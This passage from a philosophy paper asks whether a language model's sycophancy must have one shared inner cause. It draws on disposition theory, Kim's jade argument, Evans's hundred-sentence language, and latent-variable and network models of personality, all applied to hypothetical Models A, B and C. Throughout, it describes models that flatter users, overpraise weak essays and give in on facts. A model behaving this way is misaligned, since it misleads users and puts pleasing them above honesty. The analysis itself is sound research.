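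Nobody could build Block's lookup table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible sequences of 100 tokens. Most are nonsense, but even ten sensible choices for each token would give 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The table's size still matters when behavior is used as evidence, because no real system could pass a broad and unpredictable test by lookup alone. Passing one therefore remains good evidence that the system is doing something else internally.

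Real networks can memorise part of what they do, however. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, the kind of sum in which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. At first the network got every training example right and did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. Later it learned a general method, became accurate on new sums, and lost the memorised answers. A tester could have noticed the change from the network's performance on new sums, without looking inside it.

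Block's argument is about intelligence, and intuitions about traits are less firm. A recorded message that tells every caller how much the company values them is flattering in a sense, but most people would call the company the flatterer, not the recording. Even if Block's conclusion extends to traits, it doesn't support the claim that a trait requires a unified representation. Models A and B both work out their replies instead of looking them up, so the argument gives no reason to call only one of them sycophantic.

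### Whether dispositions cause anything

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Against dispositionalism*, their critique of Schwitzgebel, that a disposition can't produce behaviour by itself. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Likewise, they say, a disposition to behave in some way needs a mental event to set it off, such as the activation of a representation. This point is not very damaging on its own, at least for a language model, because a user's message could set off the disposition.

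A dispositionalist can say that the real cause of the behaviour is the disposition's causal basis, together with whatever triggers the disposition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's next objection is harder to answer. They ask what kind of thing that basis is, and they think both available answers fail.

If the basis of a belief is neural, it would have to be a huge list of alternative neural states, because nobody has found a brain area or a type of brain state that corresponds to a particular belief. Such a list is unprojectible, since researchers can't learn anything about some items on it by studying others. It would then be hard to see how beliefs could reliably produce behaviour. If the basis is psychological instead, the obvious candidates are mental representations. But if representations cause everything that people think beliefs cause, then dispositionalism has turned into representationalism,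 or the two differ only in words.

This dilemma is incomplete for traits. A belief is about something, so it is natural to expect its psychological basis to be about the same thing, but a trait such as sycophancy needn't be about anything. Its basis could be a bias towards agreement or a low threshold for backing down, which are psychological in a broad sense but don't represent anything. The basis could also be mixed, as Machery proposes for attitudes, with emotions and capacities for self-control alongside beliefs. An inner-state theorist can still reasonably claim that something inside the model causes the behaviour and that a description of the behaviour leaves this cause out.

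### Why a causal basis need not be single

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, go further than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum on one point. They hold that every disposition has a causal basis, that the disposition is distinct from this basis, and that the disposition itself has no effects, because the basis and the stimulus are enough to produce the manifestation. On this account, if sycophancy is a disposition, it is strictly false that a model's sycophancy caused it to praise an essay, since the basis of the sycophancy did. Armstrong's view avoids this result by identifying a disposition with its basis, so if fragility is the microstructure of a glass, it can cause the glass to break.

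Some metaphysicians deny that every disposition has a basis. They think the most fundamental properties in physics could be pure dispositions, with no further property underlying them. Even if they are right, a language model's traits have causes, since its behaviour depends on its billions of weights.

It may seem to follow that a sycophantic model must have one thing inside it that makes it sycophantic, but this inference confuses two claims:

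- For every flattering reply, there is some internal property that helps to cause it.
- There is some internal property that helps to cause every flattering reply.

The argument that dispositions have causal bases shows only that each flattering reply has some inner state that produces it. It doesn't follow that one state produces them all, just as everyone having a mother doesn't mean that someone is everyone's mother. The term "property-complex" in the definition by Prior and colleagues allows for several states. Hoffman's *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?* defends a similar thesis about physical objects and also leaves open whether one intrinsic characteristic or several are responsible. The stronger claim needs further evidence, such as whether the different kinds of flattery disappear together, which is roughly a test that Gareth Evans proposed.

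### What representations explain

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue from psychology. People sort cards faster and with fewer mistakes when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, though both instructions describe the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this is because people represent the second task with negations, so they have to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before sorting. A dispositionalist can say that the belief people form from the second instruction disposes them to sort more slowly, but that restates the result without explaining it.

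Another of their examples is a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith. Participants spent a long time on the very boring task of turning knobs, then agreed to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those paid $1 for this lie later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so the $1 group felt uncomfortable about having lied and got rid of the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been enjoyable. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take such findings as evidence that beliefs are concrete inner states, with laws governing how they change.

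Schwitzgebel can agree that representations explain these results and still deny that having a belief consists in having a representation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this position is unstable. They think we should take a thing's nature from the best explanation of how it behaves, so if representations explain the facts about belief, then beliefs involve representations. The two sides disagree mainly about this principle. Water is a good precedent for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, because when chemists discovered that H₂O explains how water behaves, they also discovered what water is. "Poison" is a better precedent for Schwitzgebel, because chemists can explain how cyanide and arsenic kill, but a poison is still anything that harms people in a certain way.

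Traits look more like poison, which is defined by its effects, than like water, which is defined by its composition, and even some representationalists seem to think so. Moore and Botterill accept that there are dispositional stereotypes for traits such as greed or a short temper, which have "a definite way of showing up on the behavioural surface". They deny that there are such stereotypes for beliefs, because what a person does with a belief depends on everything else in her mind. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates knew what was in his and drank it. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may jump out of bed to catch a train, or go back to sleep. Many beliefs, such as that Napoleon died on St Helena, have hardly any typical effect on behaviour. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are stored information and that dispositions are at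 most evidence of them.

This argument makes representationalism about belief more plausible, but it doesn't support the same view about traits. If anything, it suggests that beliefs and traits need different theories. The card-sorting result doesn't apply to traits either, because it depends on different ways of representing one task, and sycophancy has no content for a model to represent in different ways.

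The demand for explanation does apply to models. Suppose researchers found a state inside a model that rose when users sounded upset, fell when they asked for blunt criticism, and predicted flattery in both cases. They would understand the model's sycophancy much better than someone who had only counted flattering replies. There would still be the question, as with water and poison, of whether that state is the sycophancy or only its cause.

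### Fragmented storage

Representationalists often describe believing something as having a sentence in a "belief box". This suggests that the mind keeps all beliefs in one place, and that a sentence is either in the box or not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that the metaphor has misled people. It was meant to show that someone can take different attitudes, such as believing and hoping, to the same representation, not to explain where the mind stores things.

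Their own view is that the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, which may contradict one another. David Lewis noticed that he had believed three things about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but he had kept believing them because he had never brought them together. On this view, different situations draw on different fragments, so a person can act on a belief in one situation and on its opposite in another. For instance, someone may sincerely defend racial equality while a racist belief in another fragment leads him to cross the street.

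This allows representationalists to explain the in-between cases that Schwitzgebel uses against them. They can distinguish a failure of storage, where the information is gone, from a failure of access, where it is present but some process can't use it. A person who can no longer recall an old friend's name, but picks it out of a list, has a failure of access. Moore and Botterill add that a representation may affect a person's thinking in general or only one subsystem, and may do so daily or once in a lifetime. They see no need for a rule about which of these cases count as really believing something.

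The most prominent recent defence of representationalism, by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, therefore does not require a trait to have a single location. Their theory is compatible with a model that has one stored state that makes it flatter people about their essays and another, elsewhere in the network, that makes it echo their politics.

A theorist who posits enough fragments and failures of access could make almost any behaviour consistent with almost any belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum try to prevent this with independent tests. For example, they predict that someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets will agree with it faster than with the claim that there are fewer than 127 planets, which she has to work out. Researchers can test for failures of access more directly in a language model. If a probe detects the same state in medical and political conversations, but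 altering it changes only the political replies, then the model has the state in both settings but uses it only in the political conversations.

### Jade

Jaegwon Kim's argument from jade supports unity more than anything in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory does. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once took for one. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) considers the generalization that jade is green. If thousands of green samples seemed to confirm it but all turned out to be jadeite, they would support the claim that jadeite is green but not the claim about jade in general, because none of them were nephrite.

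Kim argues that if different physical mechanisms produce pain in different creatures, pain is like jade, and evidence about pain in humans would not support predictions about pain in octopuses or Martians. He concludes that mental properties of this kind would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". On his view, psychologists would have to study narrower properties, such as human pain, each with its own mechanism. McClamrock quotes Kim's phrase in *Emergence Unscathed* in order to dispute it.

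Kim wrote about differences between species, but his argument may be even more troubling for differences within one model. Suppose a tester gives Model B a thousand weak essays and it overpraises 900 of them. From this result she can reasonably predict how it will respond to the next essay, but not how it will talk about politics, because its political replies come from a different mechanism that she hasn't observed. With Model A, each essay is also evidence about the state that governs its political replies. People attribute traits largely to make such predictions, so a trait word that covers several unrelated mechanisms may not serve its purpose.

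Fodor replied in 1997 that pain is not like jade. Jade is simply jadeite or nephrite, and the two minerals share nothing further that makes them both jade. Being in pain means being in a state with a certain role, and there is no fixed list of states that could play it. We have to test predictions based on such a property to find out whether it supports them, and Fodor thought that the special sciences, such as psychology and economics, had a great many generalizations that had held up when tested. He admitted that he could not explain why such different mechanisms should lead to the same regularities.

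For language models, training may be part of the explanation. If the people who rate a model's replies prefer flattery on every subject, training will tend to produce it on every subject, however many mechanisms are involved. A tester who finds flattery about essays then has some reason to expect it about politics, even in Model B. But she is relying on an assumption about how developers trained the model, which fails if the raters saw only essays or if a developer has since retrained the model on only one subject. Predictions based on a shared mechanism are less vulnerable to such differences in training, which is a good practical reason to look for one.

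At most, the jade argument shows that "sycophantic" is a poor category for predicting what Model B will do. It doesn't show that Model B lacks the trait, just as the discovery that jade is two minerals didn't prove people wrong to think they owned jade.

### Distributed networks

In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon used representationalism to challenge the existence of beliefs. They argued that when people talk about beliefs, they ordinarily assume that each one is a discrete state that a person can gain or lose separately, and that can cause an action while her other beliefs play no part. Suppose Alice believes that she can read her email at the office and that her research assistant will be there. Either belief could lead her to go in, but on a particular morning she might go only because of the belief about her email.

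They then described a small neural network they had trained to judge whether sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", were true. No single part of it held the information about dogs' fur, because every weight helped to store every sentence. When they trained another network on the same sentences and one more, its weights were different throughout, and no identifiable part corresponded to the added sentence. They argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored sentence caused such a network's answer, because all of them were involved. If human memory works this way, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense of the word.

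One reply is that beliefs are patterns of activation, which can be discrete even when the weights are not. Ramsey and his colleagues answered that activation patterns are fleeting, while people keep their beliefs when asleep or thinking about something else. Andy Clark argued that a discrete structure may appear at a higher level of description. For example, statistical analysis of a network's activations can show that it groups similar inputs together, even if its individual weights show no obvious order. Dennett doubted the argument's premise that ordinary talk about beliefs assumes something so specific about what is inside people's heads.

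Work on directions has strengthened Clark's reply. A direction in activation space can involve every neuron in a layer, and researchers can still adjust it separately. In the two-number example from the first section, suppose the flattery direction is (1, 1) and another trait's direction is (1, −1). Both directions use both numbers. Adding (1, 1) to an activation raises its flattery score by 2 and leaves the other score unchanged, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Information can therefore be spread across a network and still be separable. Later layers may still mix the two, so in practice steering often has side effects. Directions also help with the objection about sleep, because a model's fixed weights determine what each direction does. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's lasting representations would be in its weights and its momentary ones in its activations.

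A counterpart to Alice's case supports the inner-state view of traits. A user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees. It may have agreed because it had stored the fact, or because it agrees with whatever users tell it. On the pattern view, the natural test is to have the user say "Sydney" instead. If the model agrees again, it is disposed to give in to users about capitals. But that doesn't settle why it agreed about Canberra, since a sycophantic model may also know the right answer and give it for that reason. To find out, researchers would have to trace what caused the Canberra reply. Anyone who thinks honest agreement really differs from flattery, even when the words are the same, already cares about inner causes. Still, this requires only that the cause of a flattering reply be separable from other causes on that occasion, and the cause could be different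 in the next conversation.

### Conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the closest published version of the demand for unity in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They ask when something researchers find inside a model, such as a direction that seems to separate true sentences from false ones, should count as a representation of what the model believes. They propose four conditions, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

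Accuracy requires the candidate to be mostly correct where the model ought to know the answer. This is a condition because true beliefs should help to explain why models perform so well. But many other properties coincide with truth in a test set, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined probes that had looked very successful. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from above 80% to between 40 and 60%.

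Coherence means the verdicts are consistent with each other. If the candidate marks a sentence as true, it should mark the negation as false, give a rephrased sentence the same verdict, and handle combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident that it is both odd and even.

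Uniformity means that the same decoding scheme works in every domain. For a simple probe, this requires one direction r and one threshold c such that, whatever the subject, the model treats a sentence as true when

r · h > c

where h is the activation. A direction that works for the sizes of numbers and fails for the locations of cities is not uniform. Nor is one that points towards truth for numbers and towards falsehood for cities, because a reader would need a different scheme for each.

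Use means the model relies on the candidate to produce its output. Researchers can test this by altering the activation so that a true sentence registers as false, then checking whether this worsens the model's answers in the way a false belief would.

Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it lets people read a model's beliefs in domains where nobody knows the right answer. They don't claim that belief must be uniform by its nature. They say a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. What counts as uniform also depends on the tools researchers have. The scheme would still be highly uniform if the layer where a belief is represented varied with the complexity of the sentence, as long as researchers had a reliable rule for finding it.

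There is some weak evidence against a uniform internal representation. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction representing truth in a model's activations could differ even between closely related kinds of sentence, such as positive and negative statements about cities. That result came from older models and fairly simple probes.

Part of Herrmann and Levinstein's case for looking inside language models has become weaker. They doubted that anyone could recover stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone, but Smolin and Wilder later succeeded in predicting the replies of the most capable models. This suggests that behaviour is a better guide than Herrmann and Levinstein expected, at least in the study's three domains.

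The conditions need some changes before they can apply to traits. Uniformity and use carry over easily. One direction should indicate flattery about essays, facts and politics alike, and changing the activation along that direction should change how much the model flatters. Coherence applies only in part. Rewording a prompt shouldn't change the reading, but flattery has no negations or conjunctions across which readings could be checked for consistency. Accuracy has to be redefined, because a trait is not true or false. The nearest equivalent is that the reading correctly predicts whether the next reply will be flattering, which tests the researcher's probe rather than how well the model represents the world.

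### Character and the self

Zare's preprint *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the same four conditions to the emotion representations that researchers have found in language models, and reports similar difficulties. The evidence is strongest for the use condition, while uniformity across subjects remains unproven. Accuracy has no direct equivalent, since an emotion can be appropriate or inappropriate but not true.

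Zare then argues that character requires more than such representations. The system must have something at stake in its continued functioning, its past must shape how it responds, and it must have an integrated self-model. The self-model keeps track of the system's limits, commitments and history, and ties its values to them firmly enough that a new prompt can't replace those values. A persona that anyone can change by steering would not meet this standard.

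This is a demand for a different kind of unity. An integrated self-model would connect a system's traits to one another, but each trait could still depend on many mechanisms. Zare warns that a single direction may fail to capture a disposition spread across a network. The argument also concerns character in Aristotle's sense, which people can judge as virtuous or vicious. Sycophancy as benchmarks measure it requires much less, since a model could lack any such character and still reliably tell people what they want to hear. Zare accepts that the paper argues for the three requirements but does not demonstrate them.

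### The view's verdicts on Models A, B and C

Model A is the easiest case for the inner-state view, because one state produces all its flattery. A strict version of the view also requires that state to be a representation. On that version, Model A is sycophantic if the state represents what the user would like to hear, but not if it is only a bias towards "yes", however much Model A flatters people. This requirement seems too strict for a trait, since a man can be hot-tempered because of his hormones, without representing anything about anger.

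Inner-state theorists can disagree about Model B. Herrmann and Levinstein do not require uniformity for traits, but a theorist who does would say that Model B has three narrower tendencies and no general trait of sycophancy. A theorist who accepts fragmented storage could say that Model B is sycophantic, provided each mechanism contains the right kind of state, such as its own estimate of what the user wants to hear. Kim's argument suggests a position between these, on which "sycophantic" is true of Model B but predicts its behavior poorly.

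On every version of the inner-state view, Model C isn't sycophantic, even if it has a stored reply for every possible conversation. This is the clearest disagreement with a purely behavioural pattern view, which has to count the enlarged Model C as sycophantic. But the entries in Model C's table are inner states that cause its replies, so the inner-state view needs a reason to exclude them. If the reason is that the entries have nothing in common, it would also exclude Model B's three mechanisms. A better reason is that each entry covers exactly one conversation, while each of Model B's mechanisms can handle conversations that nobody prepared it for. On that account, whether a mechanism counts depends on how many new cases it can handle, and a model could have a trait without a single mechanism that handles them all.

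## The view that a trait needs a shared cause, and its network rival

Some theorists could hold that a trait needs a shared cause, such as a general bias towards "yes", but that the cause doesn't have to represent anything. This position falls between requiring a representation and requiring only a pattern of behaviour. On this view, three unconnected mechanisms would not be enough for a trait, even if they produced exactly the same behaviour.

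Philosophers of language developed a test for shared causes in the 1980s. Psychologists who study personality and intelligence have a statistical counterpart, but some of them now doubt that traits have shared causes.

### A language of one hundred sentences

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names ("a", "b", "c" and so on) and ten predicates ("F", "G", "H" and so on). Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, which makes 100 sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald.

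Two obvious theories give the meanings of all the sentences. One has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. The other has only 21. Ten specify what the names refer to, ten specify what the predicates apply to, and one is the rule that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to the thing named. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so a fluent speaker's interpretations fit both. Evans thought one could still be the better account of the speaker.

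Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains that by a disposition Evans meant an underlying state that causes the behaviour. On the long theory, the speaker therefore has 100 separate states. On the short one, she has a state for each of the twenty words. Two of these states help to explain her understanding of any one sentence, and each state helps to explain her understanding of ten sentences.

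These structures lead to different patterns of learning and loss. A speaker who learns ten sentences that together contain all twenty words, and then understands the other ninety without being taught them, probably has a state for each word. A speaker with 100 separate states could lose her understanding of Fa through illness and keep the other 99 sentences. A speaker with a state for each word will lose all ten sentences containing a if she loses her state for a, and nineteen sentences if she also loses her state for F. Revision provides similar evidence. A speaker who discovers from one sentence that a refers to Harry and not John may correct only that sentence, which suggests separate states, or all ten, which suggests a single state for a.

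Evans did not regard these states as beliefs. He compared them to the state of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. Describing the rat as believing that the food is poisonous adds nothing, because the state has no effect except avoidance. A person with that belief might avoid the food, hide it from her children or serve it to an enemy, depending on what else she wanted. The speaker's state for a is like the rat's, because its only effect is to help her interpret sentences containing a.

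A shared cause of a trait is different from the model's concept of that trait. A model can use its concept of sycophancy for many purposes, but a shared cause of its own sycophancy might only make its replies more flattering.

Wright's main objection to Evans also suits the middle position. He pointed out that evidence from learning and loss supports the causal claim that a single state is involved in the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing *a*. Anyone could add that claim to the list of 100 meanings, so it gives no reason to describe the state with an axiom about what *a* refers to. This is a serious problem for a theory of meaning, but not for someone who claims only that a shared cause exists. It also means that such evidence can't by itself establish that the cause is a representation.

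### Davies's common factor

In 1987, Martin Davies restated Evans's idea as a condition on the speaker's causal structure. If the theory uses the same axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, a single state of the speaker must help explain how she arrives at each of those meanings.

This condition helps with an oddity that Wright had noticed. The short theory has 21 axioms, but Evans spoke of only 20 states. He defined the state for each word by what the speaker does with whole sentences, so anyone with all 20 already knows how to combine the words and needs no separate state for the combination rule. Davies's condition allows for a 21st state, a mechanism for combining names with predicates that is involved in all 100 sentences. Damage to it could stop the speaker from understanding any of the sentences, even if her states for the individual words were intact.

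Davies later applied the idea to neural networks. He called a process causally systematic, relative to some pattern in its inputs and outputs, if one component mechanism acts as a "causal common factor" in all the cases that fit the pattern. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, illustrates this with questions about tourist attractions. One network might answer every question about where the Eiffel Tower is through a single internal structure, while another has memorised each question with its answer. They could give the same answers, but intervening on the shared structure would affect all of them, whereas intervening on a memorised pair would affect only one.

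Davies doubted that networks with distributed representations could meet his conditions. He thought a common mechanism must respond to an identical feature in its inputs, and a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Taken strictly, this requirement would put language models in the same class as lookup tables. Budding replies that similar representations are enough, because transformers place words with related meanings close together in activation space, which lets one mechanism handle them all. Her main evidence, which she considers preliminary, is work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a fact stored in a language model and found that the change carried over to paraphrases.

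The looser condition also makes more sense for traits. A request for feedback on a poem and an argument about taxes share few words, so a mechanism that produced flattery in both would have to respond to something more abstract, such as signs of what the user hopes to hear.

### Testing Models A and B

Suppose researchers give Models A, B and C the same 300 prompts, 100 from each setting, and all three models flatter the user every time. The researchers then disable one part of each model. In Model A, all 300 flattering replies disappear, because one state produced them. In Model B, disabling the essay mechanism removes only the 100 flattering replies to essay prompts. In Model C, removing one table entry removes one flattering reply. Learning and revision should follow the same pattern.

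Davies's condition is relative to a pattern, so the verdict on Model B depends on which pattern is being explained. Model B has one common factor for flattery about essays, another for flattery about facts and a third for flattery about politics, but none for flattery in general. Someone who requires a shared cause would therefore credit it with three narrow traits and deny that it has the broad one. The same reasoning could count against Model A if "sycophancy" covered more than the 300 prompts test. If it included telling users that their business plans will succeed, for example, Model A's state would have to produce that too for the model to have the trait. Researchers have to decide what a trait includes before they can test for a shared cause.

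Some shared causes are too general to count. Disabling Model A's final layer would also remove all 300 flattering replies. If a speaker of Evans's language went deaf, she would no longer understand any of the 100 sentences when other people spoke them, but this wouldn't show that she had a single state for the whole language. The shared factor has to determine whether a reply is flattering or plain, not just whether it is coherent. After researchers disable it, the model should still write fluently and know as much as before.

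A critic could also count Model B's three mechanisms as a single state with three parts. Evans expected a complete account of the brain to settle such questions. Wright thought this was backwards, because scientists would be guided by evidence about what people learn and lose together when dividing the brain into states. His point applies to language models even though researchers can read every activation, because nothing in a list of several thousand numbers marks where one state ends and another begins. The best reason to count three mechanisms in Model B is that each can disappear without the others.

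### Traits as latent variables

Psychologists can seldom disable part of someone's mind to see what else goes with it, so they usually look for shared causes in the statistics of test scores. They treat a trait as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that researchers infer from people's responses. In the reflective model, the trait causes the responses:

x_i = λ_i·θ + ε_i

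Here x_i is the score on test i, θ is the level of the trait, and the loading λ_i measures how strongly the trait affects that score. ε_i stands for everything else that affects the score. If the trait is sycophancy, x_1 could measure a model's praise for weak essays, x_2 its readiness to back down about facts, and x_3 its tendency to echo political opinions.

The standard version assumes that the ε terms are unrelated to one another and to θ, so the trait is the only reason the scores rise and fall together. For example, three thermometers in a room tend to agree because the temperature affects them all. Once we know the temperature, an error in one thermometer doesn't help us predict the errors in the others.

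In the formative model, the responses make up the trait:

θ = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + w_3·x_3

The weights w_i determine how much each response counts. Socioeconomic status is the usual example, since researchers calculate it from income, education and occupation. A pay rise increases a person's status, but it would be odd to say that the person's status caused the pay rise. The components don't have to be correlated either, since someone with two degrees and a low income still has a status score.

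A leaderboard that averages three sycophancy benchmarks reports a formative score. The average may be a useful summary, but it doesn't explain why a model praised a particular essay. Principal component analysis also summarizes scores, by finding the weighted sum that captures as much of their variation as possible. A large first component shows that the scores vary together, but not that a shared cause makes them do so.

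To say that a trait needs a shared cause is to read the reflective model causally. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, leading defenders of the theory that personality has five main dimensions, read it this way when they say that extraversion causes people to go to parties. The formative model is closer to the pattern view, because a formative trait is nothing more than the responses that make it up.

In *Mind the gap*, Kievit and colleagues (2011) used the two models to turn theories about mind and brain into hypotheses that data could contradict. According to identity theory, a psychological property is a neural property. Brain measurements and test scores would then measure the same thing, like thermometers of different makes, and a reflective model with a single θ should fit them all.

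According to supervenience theory, any psychological difference between people requires a difference in their brains, but people who are psychologically the same can have different brains. Kievit and colleagues represent this with a formative model, in which several brain measurements jointly determine θ, a person's level of the trait. If θ were the average of three measurements, a person with readings of 3, 0 and 0 would have the trait to the same degree as a person with readings of 1, 1 and 1, but for different neural reasons.

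The researchers applied these models to personality and intelligence. Kievit concluded that supervenience agrees best with both theory and data, according to *Statistical models for reductive theories*, a page on his research from the graduate school IOPS. This is only modest support for multiple realization. The formula allows different amounts of the same three mechanisms, but not an entirely different mechanism, such as one an octopus might have. A weighted sum of brain measurements also looks like a property of the brain, so an identity theorist could accept the formula and say that θ is a complicated neural property.

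For a language model, readings along separate directions for essays, facts and politics could replace the brain measurements, and benchmark results could replace the test scores. A reflective model predicts that the three readings rise and fall together. A formative model allows them to be unrelated, as long as their weighted sum predicts flattery. Researchers could check this on checkpoints from one language model's training, since unrelated models don't share an activation space, though a direction's role may change as training continues.

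### Factors between models and within them

A factor found by comparing people describes how those people differ. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that such a factor can cause those differences without operating as a cause within any individual. To draw conclusions about what happens inside one person, researchers have to model the processes within that person.

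Two traits can be correlated one way across a group and the opposite way within each person. Faster typists, for example, may make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they are more skilled, but any one of them will probably make more mistakes if she speeds up.

In 2015, Naftali Weinberger objected to the claim about causes, arguing that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the individual. This is plausible if a cause is something that makes a difference when it is changed, since changing someone's intelligence should then affect that same person's scores. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models.

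On either view, correlations across language models are not enough to infer a shared cause inside any of them. If Weinberger is right, calling the factor a cause is a claim about the inside of each model and needs evidence from inside the model. If Borsboom and his colleagues are right, the factor may explain why models differ without explaining how any of them works.

Suppose fifty companies each train their own version of Model B. The three mechanisms are separate in every version, but companies that rely more heavily on users' ratings strengthen all three. Let t measure how heavily a company relies on ratings, and suppose each of its model's scores equals 0.7·t plus an unrelated error. Researchers who compared the fifty models would find a single factor with a loading of 0.7 on every test. The factor would be real and even causal, but it would reflect how the companies trained their models.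 Disabling one mechanism in any of the models would leave the other two as strong as before.

A comparison can also miss a shared cause that every model has. If fifty copies of Model A all had their single state at the same strength, their scores would differ only by chance, and the comparison would find no factor.

Researchers need variation within a single model, for example across conversations, instructions or stages of training. Smolin and Wilder's study of belief relied on such variation. But even when tendencies within one model rise and fall together, they may be influencing one another directly.

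### Tendencies that reinforce one another

Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues (2012), in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*, propose a network account of human personality. On the usual view, people who say they like parties also tend to say they like people because both answers reflect their extraversion. Cramer and colleagues think the two are connected more directly, because someone who likes people will enjoy parties more, make friends at them and get more invitations. On their account, extraversion is a feature of a whole system of feelings, thoughts and habits that support one another without needing a shared cause.

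Critics of this account point to biological theories that propose a shared cause. Hans Eysenck linked extraversion to the level of arousal in the brain, and Jeffrey Gray traced differences in personality to brain systems that respond to reward and punishment. Such a theory could be true even if liking people and liking parties also reinforced each other, so evidence for one kind of cause doesn't rule out the other.

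The most precise version of the network idea concerns intelligence. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists have often attributed this to a general factor, called g. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, showed that the same positive correlations can arise without g if abilities help one another to develop. A larger vocabulary makes reading easier, for instance, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. They call this mutualism and describe it with an equation adapted from ecology:

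rate of growth of x_i = a_i·x_i·(1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i·Σ_j M_ij·x_i·x_j/K_i

The first part makes ability x_i grow at a speed set by a_i until it reaches its own limit, K_i. The second part adds the help it receives from the other abilities, where M_ij is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. Growth stops when

x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij·x_j

In a model with three abilities, each ability raises the other two with a strength of 0.2. A person whose limits are all 1 ends up with a level of about 1.67 in each ability. If her first limit were 2 instead, she would end up with about 2.78 in the first ability and 1.94 in the other two, so one higher limit raises all three levels. If the limits vary equally across people but are uncorrelated, each pair of final levels correlates at 0.5. Anyone who looked only at the scores would see a strong general factor, although the model contains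 no general ability.

This account describes what happens inside each person as well as how people differ. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, argue that psychology needs such mechanistic models to unite two long-separate fields, the study of general cognitive mechanisms and the study of individual differences.

A language model's tendencies could also reinforce one another. When a model writes a reply, it reads its earlier replies in the conversation. If it has already told a user that a weak essay is superb, it may be less likely to contradict that user about a fact later on. Researchers could easily test this conjecture by writing the model's first reply themselves, making it flattering in half of the conversations and blunt in the rest, and then comparing what the model writes next.

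Disabling one part of a network also has a distinctive effect. If Model B's three mechanisms strengthened one another in the way the equation describes, again with limits of 1 and a strength of 0.2, each would settle at 1.67. Disabling the one for essays would then lower the other two to 1.25, a drop of a quarter. In the original Model B, the other two would not change, and in Model A, disabling the single state would remove all the flattery.

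If a trait requires a single shared factor, then this networked model isn't sycophantic. That is hard to defend, because its flattery in one setting is causally connected to its flattery in the others. A tester who sees it flatter in one setting therefore has good reason to expect flattery in the others, and Kim's worry about unrelated mechanisms has much less force. A defender of the shared cause could reply that the network as a whole is the shared factor. But this replaces the demand for a single state behind the manifestations with the demand that their causes be connected, which seems more reasonable anyway.

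### Equal correlations, different causes

A shared cause and a network can produce exactly the same correlations. Take the three sycophancy scores and rescale each of them, along with θ, to have a standard deviation of 1. In a reflective model where every loading is 0.7, the correlation between any two scores is the product of their loadings:

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

In the network there is no θ, only direct links between the scores. A partial correlation measures a link by giving the correlation that remains between two scores after allowing for the third. If every pair correlates at 0.49, each partial correlation is

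(0.49 − 0.49 × 0.49) / (1 − 0.49²) ≈ 0.33

So a network whose links all have partial correlations of about 0.33 also yields pairwise correlations of 0.49. The pairwise correlations are higher because any two scores are also connected through the third.

Collecting more data on these three tests would not help distinguish the models, because there are only three correlations to explain and each model has three adjustable numbers, the loadings in one and the links in the other. Adding a fourth test helps a little. There are then six correlations but only four loadings, so the single-factor model makes predictions that could fail. For instance, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 times the correlation between tests 3 and 4 must equal the correlation between tests 1 and 3 times the correlation between tests 2 and 4. Data that violate this equality would count against a single factor, but data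 that satisfy it would not rule out a network, since one with six links fits just as well.

Interventions can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose researchers could set a model's praise for essays to any level without changing its usual causes. The table compares the results, assuming that the links in the network are causal and equally strong in both directions.

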